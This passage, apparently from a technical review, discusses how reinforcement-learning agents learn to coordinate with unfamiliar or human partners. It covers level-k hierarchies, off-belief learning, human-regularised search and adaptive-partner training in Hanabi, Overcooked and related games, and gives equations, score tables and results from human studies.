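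SyKLRBR failed in the forced coordination kitchen. A level-1 agent with a random partner delivered about one meal in every 2,000 games. Once the rewards for intermediate steps were gone, it had almost nothing to learn from, and the levels above it also got worse.

The thesis is weak evidence about SyKLRBR because Vos's version differs too much from the original. Vos trained every level with a mixture of all lower levels, which is closer to a cognitive hierarchy, and about 40 per cent of the partners were random players. In the original Hanabi version, only the extra agent trained with a mixture, and less than 1 per cent of that mixture was random players. Vos's network also had no memory, so his agents could not work out during a game what kind of partner they had.

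A faithful copy might also have failed in that kitchen, because a hierarchy needs a level 0 that level 1 can learn from. Level 1 would still have had to learn entirely from a random partner, and level 2 would then have had to learn from a level 1 that could not cook. Hanabi avoids this problem because a random player's hints are still true and the team earns a point for each card it plays correctly.

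Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained agents on additional positions that an unknown partner might cause. They concluded that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they have seen too few positions, which makes the original game a poor test of zero-shot coordination. This indirectly supports the claim that synchronous training helps by widening the range of positions. It also means that SyKLRBR's steady scores in the cramped room are weak evidence of whether it prevents private codes.

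### Later human proxies

The Hanabi results are about five years old, and researchers have since built better human proxies. Researchers still use SyKLRBR as a point of comparison, although *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) replaced SyKLRBR's random level 0 with agents that had learned conventions.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, showed that simple clones of human players make unreliable test partners. They cloned two-player Hanabi policies from 101,096 games on hanab.live. When the clones played with their own copies, they scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games, because small mistakes led to positions that did not appear in the human games. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's behaviour, cut the share of zero scores to 0.1 per cent or less. The retrained clones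 predicted human moves almost as well as before.

Clone Bot had no such extra training, so some of the points that the hierarchies lost with it may have been due to its own mistakes. Cui and colleagues don't report its score when paired with a copy of itself, which would help to judge this.

With the new proxies, level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points and Other-Play 13.91. Each scored over 5 points more than agents of the same kind had with Clone Bot, so scores with different proxies can't be compared directly. The proxies averaged 22.76 with each other. Dizdarević and colleagues did not include a level-k agent or SyKLRBR, so their comparison doesn't show whether SyKLRBR would keep its small lead over off-belief learning with a better proxy. They also did not test the proxies with live players, which they describe as the ultimate check.

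Their comparison does include fictitious co-play, another method that relies on varied partners. It trains an agent with many self-play agents and with earlier versions of them saved during training. Dizdarević and colleagues used 144 partners, four versions from each of 36 self-play runs. The agent averaged 14.01 points, about the same as Other-Play. They trained only one such agent, but the result suggests that a large and varied set of partners is not enough in Hanabi if those partners learned their conventions in self-play.

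## What the bottom of the hierarchy assumes

Every level above 0 responds to the levels below it, so the behaviour of level 0 shapes the whole hierarchy. Cui and colleagues used uniformly random play as level 0. A designer could instead use a policy cloned from human records, or several policies that each follow one convention. This choice determines what the first learner can infer from its partner's moves, and therefore what later levels can build on.

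### One hint, three starting points

Suppose all five Hanabi stacks show a 1, so every 2 is playable. Your partner hints "red" and points to one of your cards. The only red card you can see is the 1 on the table. Two of the other nine red cards are 2s, so on grounded information alone your card has a 22 per cent chance of being playable.

If your partner hints at random, you can't improve on that estimate. A level-1 player trained with a random partner therefore learns to leave the card alone. Cui and colleagues chose random play for this reason, and because it doesn't favour one colour over another.

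People don't hint at random. In the hanab.live games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed, cards played right after a colour hint failed 41 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information. A level-1 player trained with a good clone of these people could learn immediately to play a card hinted as red.

A hierarchy with a clone at the bottom would also inherit whatever the clone had missed. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games, and it learned to play newly hinted cards much as people do. It did not reproduce people's success at playing one card after a colour hint about another. When people made such plays, they failed 61 percentage points less often than predicted, while the clone failed about 6 points more often. Only about 1 per cent of plays in the clone's source games were of this kind, so it had few examples to learn from. The test also put the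 clone at a disadvantage, because its partner was an off-belief agent that almost never gives such hints.

The third option is a set of policies that each follow one convention, as in *ConventionPlay*. If level 0 always uses colour hints to mark playable cards, level 1 learns to play cards that receive a colour hint, but it will misread a partner that uses rank hints instead. Training with both kinds of partner gives level 1 a reason to work out which kind it is playing with.

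The lever game shows how this differs from random play. Suppose there are ten level-0 players, each of whom pulls the same lever every round, and no two use the same one. An agent paired with one of them at random does no better in the first round than it would with a random player, but from the second round on it can copy the lever it saw. A random player has no habit to copy, so training with one gives an agent no practice at recognising conventions. The drawback of training with level-0 players who have fixed habits is that the agent practises only with conventions that the designer thought of or that self-play happened to produce.

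### Reading the past and predicting the future

In an ordinary hierarchy, level 1 uses level 0 both to interpret its partner's past moves and to predict the partner's future ones. Assuming that past moves were random is cautious, because it prevents level 1 from reading a private code into a hint. But assuming that future moves will be random makes for terrible predictions, because it implies that the partner will ignore everything it learns.

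*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) separates what an agent assumes about past moves from what it assumes about future ones. Its level-1 agent interprets past moves as if level 0 had made them, but expects both players to follow the level-1 policy from then on.

In the earlier position with five 1s on the table, you could hint "2" if your partner holds a red 2 and no other 2s.

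- **Ordinary level 1** expects a random reply. If your partner has 16 legal moves, the chance that it plays the red 2 next is 1 in 16 whether you hint or not. You might still hint as a safe way to pass the turn, but you have no reason to prefer this hint to any other.
- **Off-belief level 1** expects a sensible reply. Your partner will treat the hint as if you had picked it at random, but the rules still guarantee that the card is a 2, and every 2 is playable. Your partner plays it, and the team gains a point for one information token.

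The off-belief agent would not hint "red" to get the same card played, because its partner would see only a 22 per cent chance of success.

To write this down, let h be everything a player has seen and s a complete situation, including the player's hidden hand. B₀(s | h) is the probability of s if all past moves came from the level-0 policy π₀. The value of a move a is then

Q(a | h) = Σₛ B₀(s | h) × V(s, a),

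where V(s, a) is the expected number of further points if the player makes move a in situation s and everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The new policy chooses moves with probability

π₁(a | h) = e^(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(b | h)/T).

This is the logit rule with λ = 1/T. As T approaches zero, the player almost always picks the move with the highest value. To build level 2, the designer replaces π₀ with π₁ and repeats the procedure.

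Hu and colleagues first tested the method in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

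If Bob acts at random, Alice's best choice is to end the game, because removing the barrier carries a penalty of 5 and Bob's action would then earn only (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 = 0.17 on average. Level 1 of the cognitive hierarchy learned to end the game. Its higher levels moved directly to arbitrary light-bulb codes, which earned 10 or lost 10 when agents from different runs were paired. Level 1 of off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 with partners from any run.

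### What the method guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for any π₀ and any T above zero. On the last turn there is no future to predict, so the choice follows from the beliefs, which depend only on π₀. Each earlier choice follows from the beliefs and the choices already worked out for later turns. Self-play has no such fixed starting point, because the meaning of a hint depends on a policy that is still changing in response to what hints mean.

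They also prove that each level paired with a copy of itself scores at least as well as the level below paired with its own copy, apart from a possible loss of up to t_max × T/e, where t_max is the maximum number of turns. The ladder property of ordinary level-k hierarchies covers only the scores of neighbouring levels paired with each other.

The choice of level 0 also matters less than in an ordinary hierarchy. As T approaches zero, any π₀ that ignores its private information leads to a policy that plays as well as possible on grounded information alone. In theory, a level 0 that mostly discards and rarely hints would work as well as one that moves uniformly at random. Hu and colleagues still use random play because it produces the varied games they need for training.

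Random play in Hanabi gives away a little private information. A hint must match at least one card, so a random player has fewer legal hints when its partner's cards share colours or ranks, and each remaining hint becomes more likely. *The Convention Gap* reports that in simulations with random legal hints, plays failed 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, which is too small a difference to matter much.

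A single solution does not always lead players to coordinate. The proofs assume that players take turns, but in the lever game they choose at the same time. Hu and colleagues suggest treating such moves as a sequence in which the second player cannot see the first player's move. The second player would then assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, so the nine 1-point levers would be tied again and separate agents would still match only one time in nine.

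### Training on imagined hands

Nobody can calculate these values for every possible Hanabi history, so Hu and colleagues approximate them with two networks. They train a belief network on games played by the level below, until it can propose plausible hands for a player given what that player has seen. Then they train the new policy:

1. The agent plays a game in the usual way and chooses a move.
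2. The training program draws a hand from the belief network and sets up a copy of the game in which the agent holds that hand.
3. In the copy, the agent makes its chosen move and its partner replies with the current version of the new policy.
4. The program uses the imagined points, plus the estimated value of the agent's next turn, as the training target:

   r′ₜ + r′ₜ₊₁ + max_a Q(a | τ′ₜ₊₂).

The original game continues unchanged. Only the target comes from the imagined one.

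A simpler approach would let level 0 play the first part of each game and then have the agent take over. That would give the right beliefs, but random players rarely reach the positions that good players do. Giving an ordinary self-play agent the level-0 beliefs as an extra input would not work either, because the agent could still develop private codes.

The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen position, whereas an ordinary hierarchy only needs to play games from the beginning. Starting from any position is easy for a card game in software but may be impossible for a task that exists only in the physical world.

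### Scores by level

Each row averages five training runs in two-player Hanabi.

| Off-belief level | Own copy | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 15.61 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

Level 1 earns almost 21 points without relying on any convention. It knows both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays. It knows only the rank of another 28 per cent, and when the researchers inspected these plays, the cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

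As their level rises, the agents play steadily better with Color Bot, but after level 2 they play worse with Rank Bot. Fukushima and Puphal's analysis suggests that this is because agents at higher levels increasingly treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. At level 5, which Hu and colleagues trained but did not include in their published results, 40 per cent of plays immediately follow a colour hint about the card. Judging by literal information alone, 41 per cent of those plays should fail, but fewer than 1 per cent do. A hierarchy that starts with no conventions can therefore still develop one that a particular partner doesn't share.

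Separate runs mostly agree on the common conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found large differences between runs only in rare situations, each making up less than 1 per cent of plays. It is unknown whether agents built by separate teams would agree as much, because Wolski and colleagues tested different implementations only for Other-Play.

Hu and colleagues report 16.76 for level 4 with Clone Bot, which is higher than the figure Cui and colleagues used. Using the higher figure would turn SyKLRBR's small lead into a deficit of 0.17 points, so neither method has a clear lead with this proxy.

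In three-player Hanabi, level 2 scored highest with Clone Bot, at 14.09 points.

### Why level 5 is not five steps of human reasoning

In experiments with unfamiliar games, the average person takes about one or two steps of reasoning. In the synchronous hierarchy of Cui and colleagues, level 5 was the best partner for Clone Bot, which imitates people. These two numbers count different things, so we can't conclude from them that people reason far more deeply in Hanabi. No experiment has measured people and trained agents on one scale of depth, so much of the following explanation is inferred from separate studies.

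Level 5 was also the best partner for Color Bot and Rank Bot, which researchers trained without a hierarchy. Its high scores therefore show that it plays better than the levels below it, not that Clone Bot reasons at level 4.

The starting points also differ. Researchers count levels from an obvious first guess in a guessing game, but from a player that throws away its lives in Hanabi. A Hanabi agent probably needs about three levels to read hints as a newcomer does, so by this rough estimate, level 5 would be about two steps above a newcomer.

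Hanabi is also long, and each level of an ordinary hierarchy adds planning as well as reasoning about the partner. Hu and colleagues point out that even in a turn-based game with no hidden information, where players don't have to work out what a partner knows, such a hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has moves. A level-1 player plans for random replies, so it can be sure of playing well only on the last move. A level-2 player can rely on a good last move and plan the one before it, and each further level adds one more move.

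Off-belief learning gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from planning. Its level 1 agent scored 13.56 with Clone Bot without inferring anything from why its partner made a move. That is about four-fifths of the way from level 1 of the synchronous hierarchy to level 5, so most of the improvement is available to an agent that only plans well and uses literal information. Off-belief level 2 adds 2.5 points, and the next two levels together add only 0.7. This pattern fits more easily with people who take one or two steps of reasoning, although it does not measure their depth.

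Experienced players also don't have to work out conventions during the game, because the hanab.live community teaches them. Fukushima and Puphal found that pairs who were nearly strangers already failed 22 percentage points less often than expected from literal information, compared with 26 points for all pairs. The researchers suggest that taught conventions may be reasoning that a community has turned into rules over many years. Artificial agents similarly do their step-by-step reasoning in training. Clone Bot imitates players from a different site, who may rely less on taught conventions, so this teaching explains less about its scores.

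Fukushima and Puphal also tried to estimate human depth directly. They modeled people's play as a mixture of the five off-belief levels, with Poisson weights set by an average depth τ, and fixed this procedure in advance. The best-fitting τ reached their upper limit of 8, so they reported no estimate. In 16 of 20 situations, people beat the literal prediction by more than any agent level did, which no mixture of levels can reproduce. In the other four, agents changed little after level 2 or 3, and people were close to them. A later fit to those four situations alone gave τ = 4.27, but Fukushima and Puphal base no claim on it.

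### Starting from human play

A designer with enough records of human games can train a clone that imitates the players, then train an agent as a best response to the clone. This is a one-step hierarchy with people at the bottom. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) identifies two weaknesses in this method. A clone often plays worse than the people it imitates, so the agent never practises with strong players. The agent may also find unusual moves that make the clone play better but would confuse a person.

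Their method, piKL3, keeps the agent close to human habits. It starts with a clone trained on about 240,000 games from Board Game Arena. They then use a search procedure, which tries out moves in simulated continuations of the game, to generate stronger but still human-like play. The basic rule is

P(a) ∝ π_h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where π_h(a) is the probability that the clone would choose move a. When λ is large, the result is close to the clone. When λ is small, the value of the move dominates. (In economists' models of noisy choice, λ has the opposite effect.)

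Suppose the clone chooses a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and a rarer one 10 per cent of the time, and the rarer move is worth one point more. With λ = 10, the rarer move's probability rises to only 11 per cent. With λ = 1 it rises to 23 per cent, and with λ = 0.1 the rarer move is almost certain.

Hu and colleagues build the agent in three stages:

1. They generate 250,000 games with λ around 1, 2, 5 or 10 and train a new human model on them. It represents a range of skill levels, with average scores from 21.81 to 22.66, compared with 19.72 for the original clone. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.
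2. They train a best response to this model, adding 0.1 × log π_h(a) to the value of each move. In the example above, the agent would choose the rarer move only if it were worth at least 0.22 points more than the familiar one.
3. During real games, the agent searches a few moves ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

Unlike most research on hierarchies, this study tested the agents with people. Each of 56 testers played one game with a human expert, one with a plain best response to the original clone, and one with piKL3. The agents had random usernames and varied their response times so testers could not easily tell who they were playing with.

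| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

(The other two testers were newcomers.)

The plain best response averaged 23.19 with its clone but 16.73 with people. Some of the drop may come from the agent exploiting the clone's mistakes, and some from differences between the testers and the people in the records.

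Human experts did very well with each other but badly with beginners. This may be because experts rely on conventions that beginners don't know, though beginners would also make more mistakes with any partner. The clone-based agents did better with beginners than the experts did, probably because their training records came from a more varied group of players.

The difference between the two agents was too small to be reliable, so Hu and colleagues had experts play repeatedly with both in a second experiment. piKL3 averaged 22.23 points and the plain best response 21.21 (p = 0.097). piKL3 also achieved perfect scores in 32 per cent of games, compared with 23 per cent for the plain best response (p = 0.058). The results suggest that staying close to human habits helps an agent play with experts, but they are inconclusive and don't show which of the three stages mattered.

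Neither experiment included an off-belief agent or an ordinary hierarchy. Hu and colleagues thought the comparison would be unfair, because those methods use no human data and score about 16 with a similar clone.

### The 2025 challenge

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues set up, compares methods with and without human data. It tests how well an agent can cooperate with human proxies when its designers have only a small number of human games.

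The organisers trained two proxies for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player Hanabi. When they retrained the cloned players by self-play, they minimised

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(clone, proxy),

where L is the usual self-play training loss and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have moved from the clone's. They keep the proxies on a server to stop entrants training against them. Entrants must register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. For training, they receive 1,858 two-player games, while the organisers used 101,096.

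The two-player proxies predicted 63 per cent of human moves in unseen games, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones. They also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. These checks suggest that the proxies behave like people on average, but would not show whether they had lost a rare convention.

The table compares two-player agents by their average score with the proxies and their error in predicting human moves. A lower error is better.

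| Agent | Human games available | Score with proxies | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone of all the games | 101,096 | 22.59 | 5.00 |

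The clone trained on the public games predicted human moves better than any other agent limited to that data, but it was the worst partner, presumably because it fails in unfamiliar positions. A best response to such a clone still averaged 19.41. So level 1 can learn something useful about how people behave even when level 0 is a very poor player.

Off-belief learning beat every method that used human data when only 1,858 human games were available, but with all 101,096 games, the best response to a clone scored 1.55 points higher. That agent had an advantage, however, because the proxies learned from the same games.

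Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, an older language model, without training it on Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 points in the two-player game, and 9.91 when the prompt included a description of the hanab.live conventions. They ran only 100 games for each prompt, but the difference suggests that describing the conventions can partly make up for a lack of experience. Even with the description, the model scored far below agents trained with off-belief learning.

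Off-belief learning may do worse with real hanab.live players than with the proxies. Fukushima and Puphal found that its agents seldom use hints about one card to get another played, although people on the site do this regularly. If the proxies lost this habit, the challenge would not penalise agents that fail to understand it. Fukushima and Puphal tested only their own clone, which learned from far fewer games, so it is unknown whether the proxies have the same weakness.

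Off-belief learning can in theory use any policy at level 0, including a human clone. An agent trained this way would interpret past moves as a person's, but would still expect its partner to follow the agent's own policy from then on. That expectation could make it play worse with real people. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments in 2021 all started from random play, so they don't show whether better beliefs about the past would make up for this.

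## Partners that adapt to the agent

In the Hanabi hierarchies, each level inferred more from a partner's hints than the level below it. When the same partners play a game many times, researchers often use levels to describe how flexible a player is instead. A level-0 player follows one convention whatever its partner does. A level-1 player watches its partner and adapts. A level-2 player takes into account that its partner may be adapting too.

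Suppose two strangers repeatedly play a game with ten levers, and they score 1 point whenever they both pull the same one. Copying the partner's last choice works if the partner always pulls the same lever, but if both players copy, they can swap levers forever without matching. A level-2 player would pull the same lever twice, so a partner who copies would match it on the second pull.

### No learner can cope with every partner

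Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether a player could learn to cooperate with any adaptive partner at all. Their players, Alice and Bob, repeat one simple game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her score is her average payoff in the long run, and her regret is how far it falls short of what the best simple strategy, such as "always pull lever 4", would have earned:

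regret = max over e of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

Here π is Alice's strategy, φ is Bob's, e is one of the simple strategies, and V is the long-run average. The first term accounts for how Bob would have reacted if Alice had played e from the start.

Some partners make regret unavoidable because a single wrong choice permanently reduces their cooperation. Suppose Bob cooperates fully, which earns Alice 2 points a round, until she makes the wrong choice once. After that, she gets only 1 point a round. If there are two such Bobs, and the wrong choice with one is the right choice with the other, the best average she can guarantee is 1.5 points a round.

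Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only partners who forgive everything. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if, for every simple strategy e and every history of play h,

V(e, φ | h) = μₑ.

Whatever Alice has done before, she gets the same long-run average from e if she commits to it now.

Earlier learning methods with guarantees also required Bob to respond within a limited time, so that Alice could try each option for long enough and then compare them. Many common learning rules break that condition. In fictitious play, for example, Bob best-responds to how often Alice has made each choice. If she has pulled lever 1 a thousand times, she has to pull lever 2 more than a thousand times before he switches.

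The theorem says that forgiveness is not enough. In some games with N options, where N is at least 3, every learning algorithm has an open-ended partner with whom its regret is at least

½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as you like. With ten levers this comes to about 0.32. Some lever would have earned Alice a full point per round, but she averages at most about 0.68.

The proof builds Bob around Alice's weakness:

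- **Alice eventually settles on one lever.** Bob pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that he would match her only on the lever she was least likely to choose. With ten levers, she averages at most about 0.2.
- **Alice never stops exploring.** Bob predicts how long she will stay with her current lever and plays at random until just after that. He would then match her on any lever, but she nearly always leaves too early and averages about 0.1.

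An algorithm that might do either faces whichever Bob hurts it more.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which Bob's designer knows Alice's algorithm, and it doesn't show that partners like Bob are common. For algorithms that might either settle or explore forever, Bob's strategy may be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

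They suggest limiting Bob to strategies that make sense given some belief about Alice, and a cognitive hierarchy is one way to do this. Level 0 would contain all strategies that never change, level 1 would adapt to those, and higher levels would reason about adaptive partners. If Bob's level has an upper limit, he can still adapt in complicated ways, but he needs a reason for what he does. They leave algorithms with guarantees under this assumption to later research.

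A hierarchy doesn't automatically exclude the awkward partners. Suppose Alice always pulls lever 4, and Bob plays at random for a million rounds and then matches only lever 4. If Bob's score is a long-run average, he is still a perfect reply to Alice, because no finite opening affects that average. He is no longer a perfect reply if the early rounds count towards his score, which they do in practice because researchers train agents in short episodes.

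### Learning to lead

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained such a hierarchy in a version of Overcooked where a counter divides the kitchen. Each of the three recipes needs one ingredient from each side, so neither cook can make a meal alone. The cooks can't talk, and they have 40 time steps to settle on a recipe and deliver it. The same pair plays five episodes in a row.

The training has three stages:

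1. The designers write three level-0 cooks by hand. Each one makes only its own recipe.
2. They train level-1 agents with all three cooks. These agents have a memory, which lets them work out which cook they are with. Ten of them become training partners, and another ten serve as test partners.
3. They freeze the ten training partners and train a level-2 agent with them. The agent doesn't know which of the ten it is playing with.

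Biswas and colleagues trained two versions of each of six architectures, one only with fixed level-0 cooks and the other with adaptive level-1 partners, to separate the effect of the training from that of the network design. PACE, for example, trains a network to recognise which partner it is playing with and rewards it for finding out. The table shows each agent's success with new adaptive partners and how often it committed to a recipe before its partner did.

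| Architecture | Success, fixed training partners | Success, adaptive training partners | Commits first, fixed training partners | Commits first, adaptive training partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% | – | – |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% | 24% | 92% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% | 46% | 73% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% | 23% | 94% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% | 38% | 76% |
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% | 45% | 80% |

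Every architecture did better after training with adaptive partners. Biswas and colleagues do not list PACE's gain among the differences that were significant across partners, but at 27 points it is large compared with their reported spread between partners.

The gains measure how well agents play with new partners similar to their training partners. Agents of each architecture played with level-1 partners of the same architecture, which had learned from the same three cooks as the training partners. Because the partners differed between rows, the table is also a poor basis for comparing architectures.

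The agents' behaviour helps explain the gains. A level-1 agent learns with partners who always start on their own recipe, so it can wait to see which one they choose. When paired with level-0 cooks, it committed after them in 85.5 per cent of episodes. Two agents that have both learned to wait can do so until time runs out. A level-2 agent trains with partners that wait, so it does better by starting first. It committed first in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and in 84 per cent of those, the first ingredient its partner picked up belonged to the same recipe.

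The success rate was 88.7 per cent when the level-2 agent committed first and 83.1 per cent when it followed, which was not a significant difference. This comparison is weak evidence of how much leading helps, because it excludes episodes in which neither cook put an ingredient on the plate, where hesitation did the most damage. The table is more informative, since the architectures that led most often after nested training were also the most successful.

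The result also held outside Overcooked, in a game where two players have to stand next to the same piece of fruit and pick it up at the same moment. The level-2 agent succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes with new adaptive partners, compared with 58 per cent for the best agent trained only with fixed partners. The level-2 agent also succeeded in 94 per cent of episodes with fixed partners, so it could still follow a partner.

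### Playing with people

Biswas and colleagues also recruited 25 people online. Each played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, in an order that varied between participants. They delivered a meal in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = .024). Results with NestRL improved over the five episodes of a round while those with PACE stayed flat, and the two trends differed significantly (p = .008).

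People rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 versus 2.56 out of 7). They also rated it as more proactive, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .071). The lack of a clear difference is slightly surprising, because taking the initiative distinguished level-2 agents in the tests with artificial partners. Biswas and colleagues report who committed first only for artificial pairs, so it is unclear whether people waited for the agent to lead.

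The difference between the two agents varied widely across participants. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 57 percentage points, twice the average difference, so some people probably did better with PACE.

The study also can't show that nested training caused the improvement, because the PACE agent differed from NestRL in architecture as well as in having trained with fixed partners. With artificial partners, PACE did as well as NestRL once both had nested training. Researchers could isolate the effect by having people play with two agents of the same architecture, one trained with fixed partners and one with adaptive ones.

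### Partners that know only some conventions

Leading works best for an agent when its partner can follow any lead. A person may know only some of the ways to do a task, and an agent that insists on one the person doesn't know will fail.

*ConventionPlay* prepares agents for this. Loftin, who co-wrote the impossibility result, is also one of its three authors. Sriraman and colleagues train many pairs by self-play and measure how well agents from different pairs play together. Agents that score similarly with the same partners go into one group, which the researchers treat as a convention. These agents are level 0. Each level-1 agent then trains with a random selection of conventions, at least two but never all of them. The level-2 agent trains with both levels, so it meets some partners that will never change and others that can follow only certain leads. (In a workshop version from April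 2026, Sriraman and colleagues instead set a ceiling on how valuable a convention each level-1 agent could learn.)

This gives the agent a reason to probe, which means trying a better convention to see whether its partner will switch. Suppose the partner keeps pulling a lever worth 0.5 points, another lever is worth 1, and 20 rounds are left. The agent could pull the better lever for three rounds, then go back if the partner hasn't switched. With a fixed partner, the agent loses 1.5 points. If the partner switches after those three rounds, the agent earns 17 points instead of 10. Probing is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above about 18 per cent.

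Sriraman and colleagues observed this behaviour in a similar game with eight actions and 20 rounds. When a fixed partner kept choosing the least valuable action, most other agents matched it within one to three rounds. The *ConventionPlay* agent probed for three to six rounds before matching it. The researchers also tested partners that adapted for a set number of rounds and then repeated their last action. The agent's advantage was greater when the partner adapted for longer.

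*ConventionPlay* also uses two other tasks. In one, two players have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the other, Task-Relay, they build an object together. The table covers the case where every convention has a different value. It compares *ConventionPlay* with the paper's five-level version of SyKLRBR, the design that adds a best response to a hierarchy. Scores are percentages of the highest score in the task. Some partners can't reach that score with anyone, so the results with fixed and adaptive partners are not directly comparable.

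| Task | Fixed partners, *ConventionPlay* | Fixed partners, SyKLRBR | Adaptive partners, *ConventionPlay* | Adaptive partners, SyKLRBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.2 | 52.6 | 25.7 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 3.3 |

Sriraman and colleagues say that probing lowers scores with fixed partners by no more than 5 per cent. That roughly matches this table, but the drop was larger in Task-Relay when only some of the conventions differed in value. In that setting, *ConventionPlay* scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best other method scored 81.3.

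Biswas and colleagues tested limited partners too, in a larger kitchen with six recipes. There were three types of adaptive partner, each able to make only two of the recipes. The NestRL agent succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes, while agents trained with fixed partners succeeded in 28 to 41 per cent. Biswas and colleagues did not report nested training for the other architectures in this kitchen, so NestRL's higher success rate could come from its training, its architecture or both.

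One interpretation is that the agent's first ingredient tests what its partner can make. Partners responded after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they could not. But the first ingredient suited the partner in 87 per cent of episodes, as expected if the agent guessed among three partner types in the first of five episodes and remembered the answer in the other four. When the agent guessed wrong, the episode usually failed. It then switched to a suitable ingredient 61 per cent of the time, and only 21 per cent of those episodes succeeded. Probing in this kitchen therefore seems to help mainly in later episodes.

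GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, did well at leading without any such training. It chose from a list of actions, such as picking up an ingredient or waiting, while a program handled the movement. It succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes when its adaptive partner could make every recipe, but in only 33 per cent in the larger kitchen. Its success rate there rose from 16 per cent in the first episode of a round to 46 per cent in the fifth, so it learned about its partner, though slowly.

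### When both players wait

Sriraman and colleagues' results for Task-Relay show that choosing among equally valuable conventions can be challenging, even though any shared choice is as good as another. This contradicts their own statement that the choice poses little challenge.

Two players build one object by applying tools in any of five valid sequences. Only the player holding the object can work on it. Changing tools takes time, so the other player should be preparing the next tool. The table shows scores when all five sequences are worth the same. The researchers trained one group of adaptive partners and programmed the other by hand.

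| Method | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-programmed adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 90.0 | 82.7 | 76.9 |
| SyKLRBR, five levels | 87.6 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| SyKLRBR, two levels | 87.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| *ConventionPlay* | 83.1 | 83.2 | 70.8 |

Sriraman and colleagues attribute the failure to a deadlock. With a fixed partner, an agent can wait to see which tool its partner prepares and then prepare the one that comes next. If both players wait, each repeats actions that commit it to nothing, and nobody builds the object. The hand-programmed partners never choose a production method, so they always wait.

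SyKLRBR's failure is harder to explain, because its upper levels had trained with adaptive partners. An exact best response to a mixture that includes a waiting partner would not get stuck with that partner. It could pause briefly and then start if nothing happened, since a fixed partner would have started at once. The pause would do little harm with either kind of partner.

Sriraman and colleagues did not investigate this, but at least two explanations are possible. First, SyKLRBR may have met too few adaptive partners. The researchers say their version trained each level with a uniform mixture of all lower levels, and it started from 30 fixed agents in Task-Relay. If each higher level added one agent and all agents were equally likely partners, level 2 would have met an adaptive partner in one game out of 31. Training could easily miss a strategy that helps so rarely. *ConventionPlay* did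 better with more level-1 agents, up to a moderate number, which fits this explanation.

Second, the adaptive partners in the hierarchy may not have waited indefinitely. A level-1 agent trains with partners who start immediately, so training doesn't shape its behaviour after a long silence, and it might start by itself after a while. A level-2 agent could then wait too and still score well in training, but it would get stuck with an adaptive partner that never starts. *ConventionPlay* is less exposed to this problem because it trains many different level-1 agents, which are unlikely to all start by themselves.

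Fictitious co-play avoided the deadlock without any level-1 partners. Its training partners include earlier, less skilled versions of self-play agents, and some of those probably hesitate or make mistakes, which would give the agent a reason to start. Its success may have been partly luck. When some production methods were worth more than others, it averaged 43.4 with the trained adaptive partners, but the standard deviation across five runs was 36.4, so the agent evidently learned to start in some runs and not in others.

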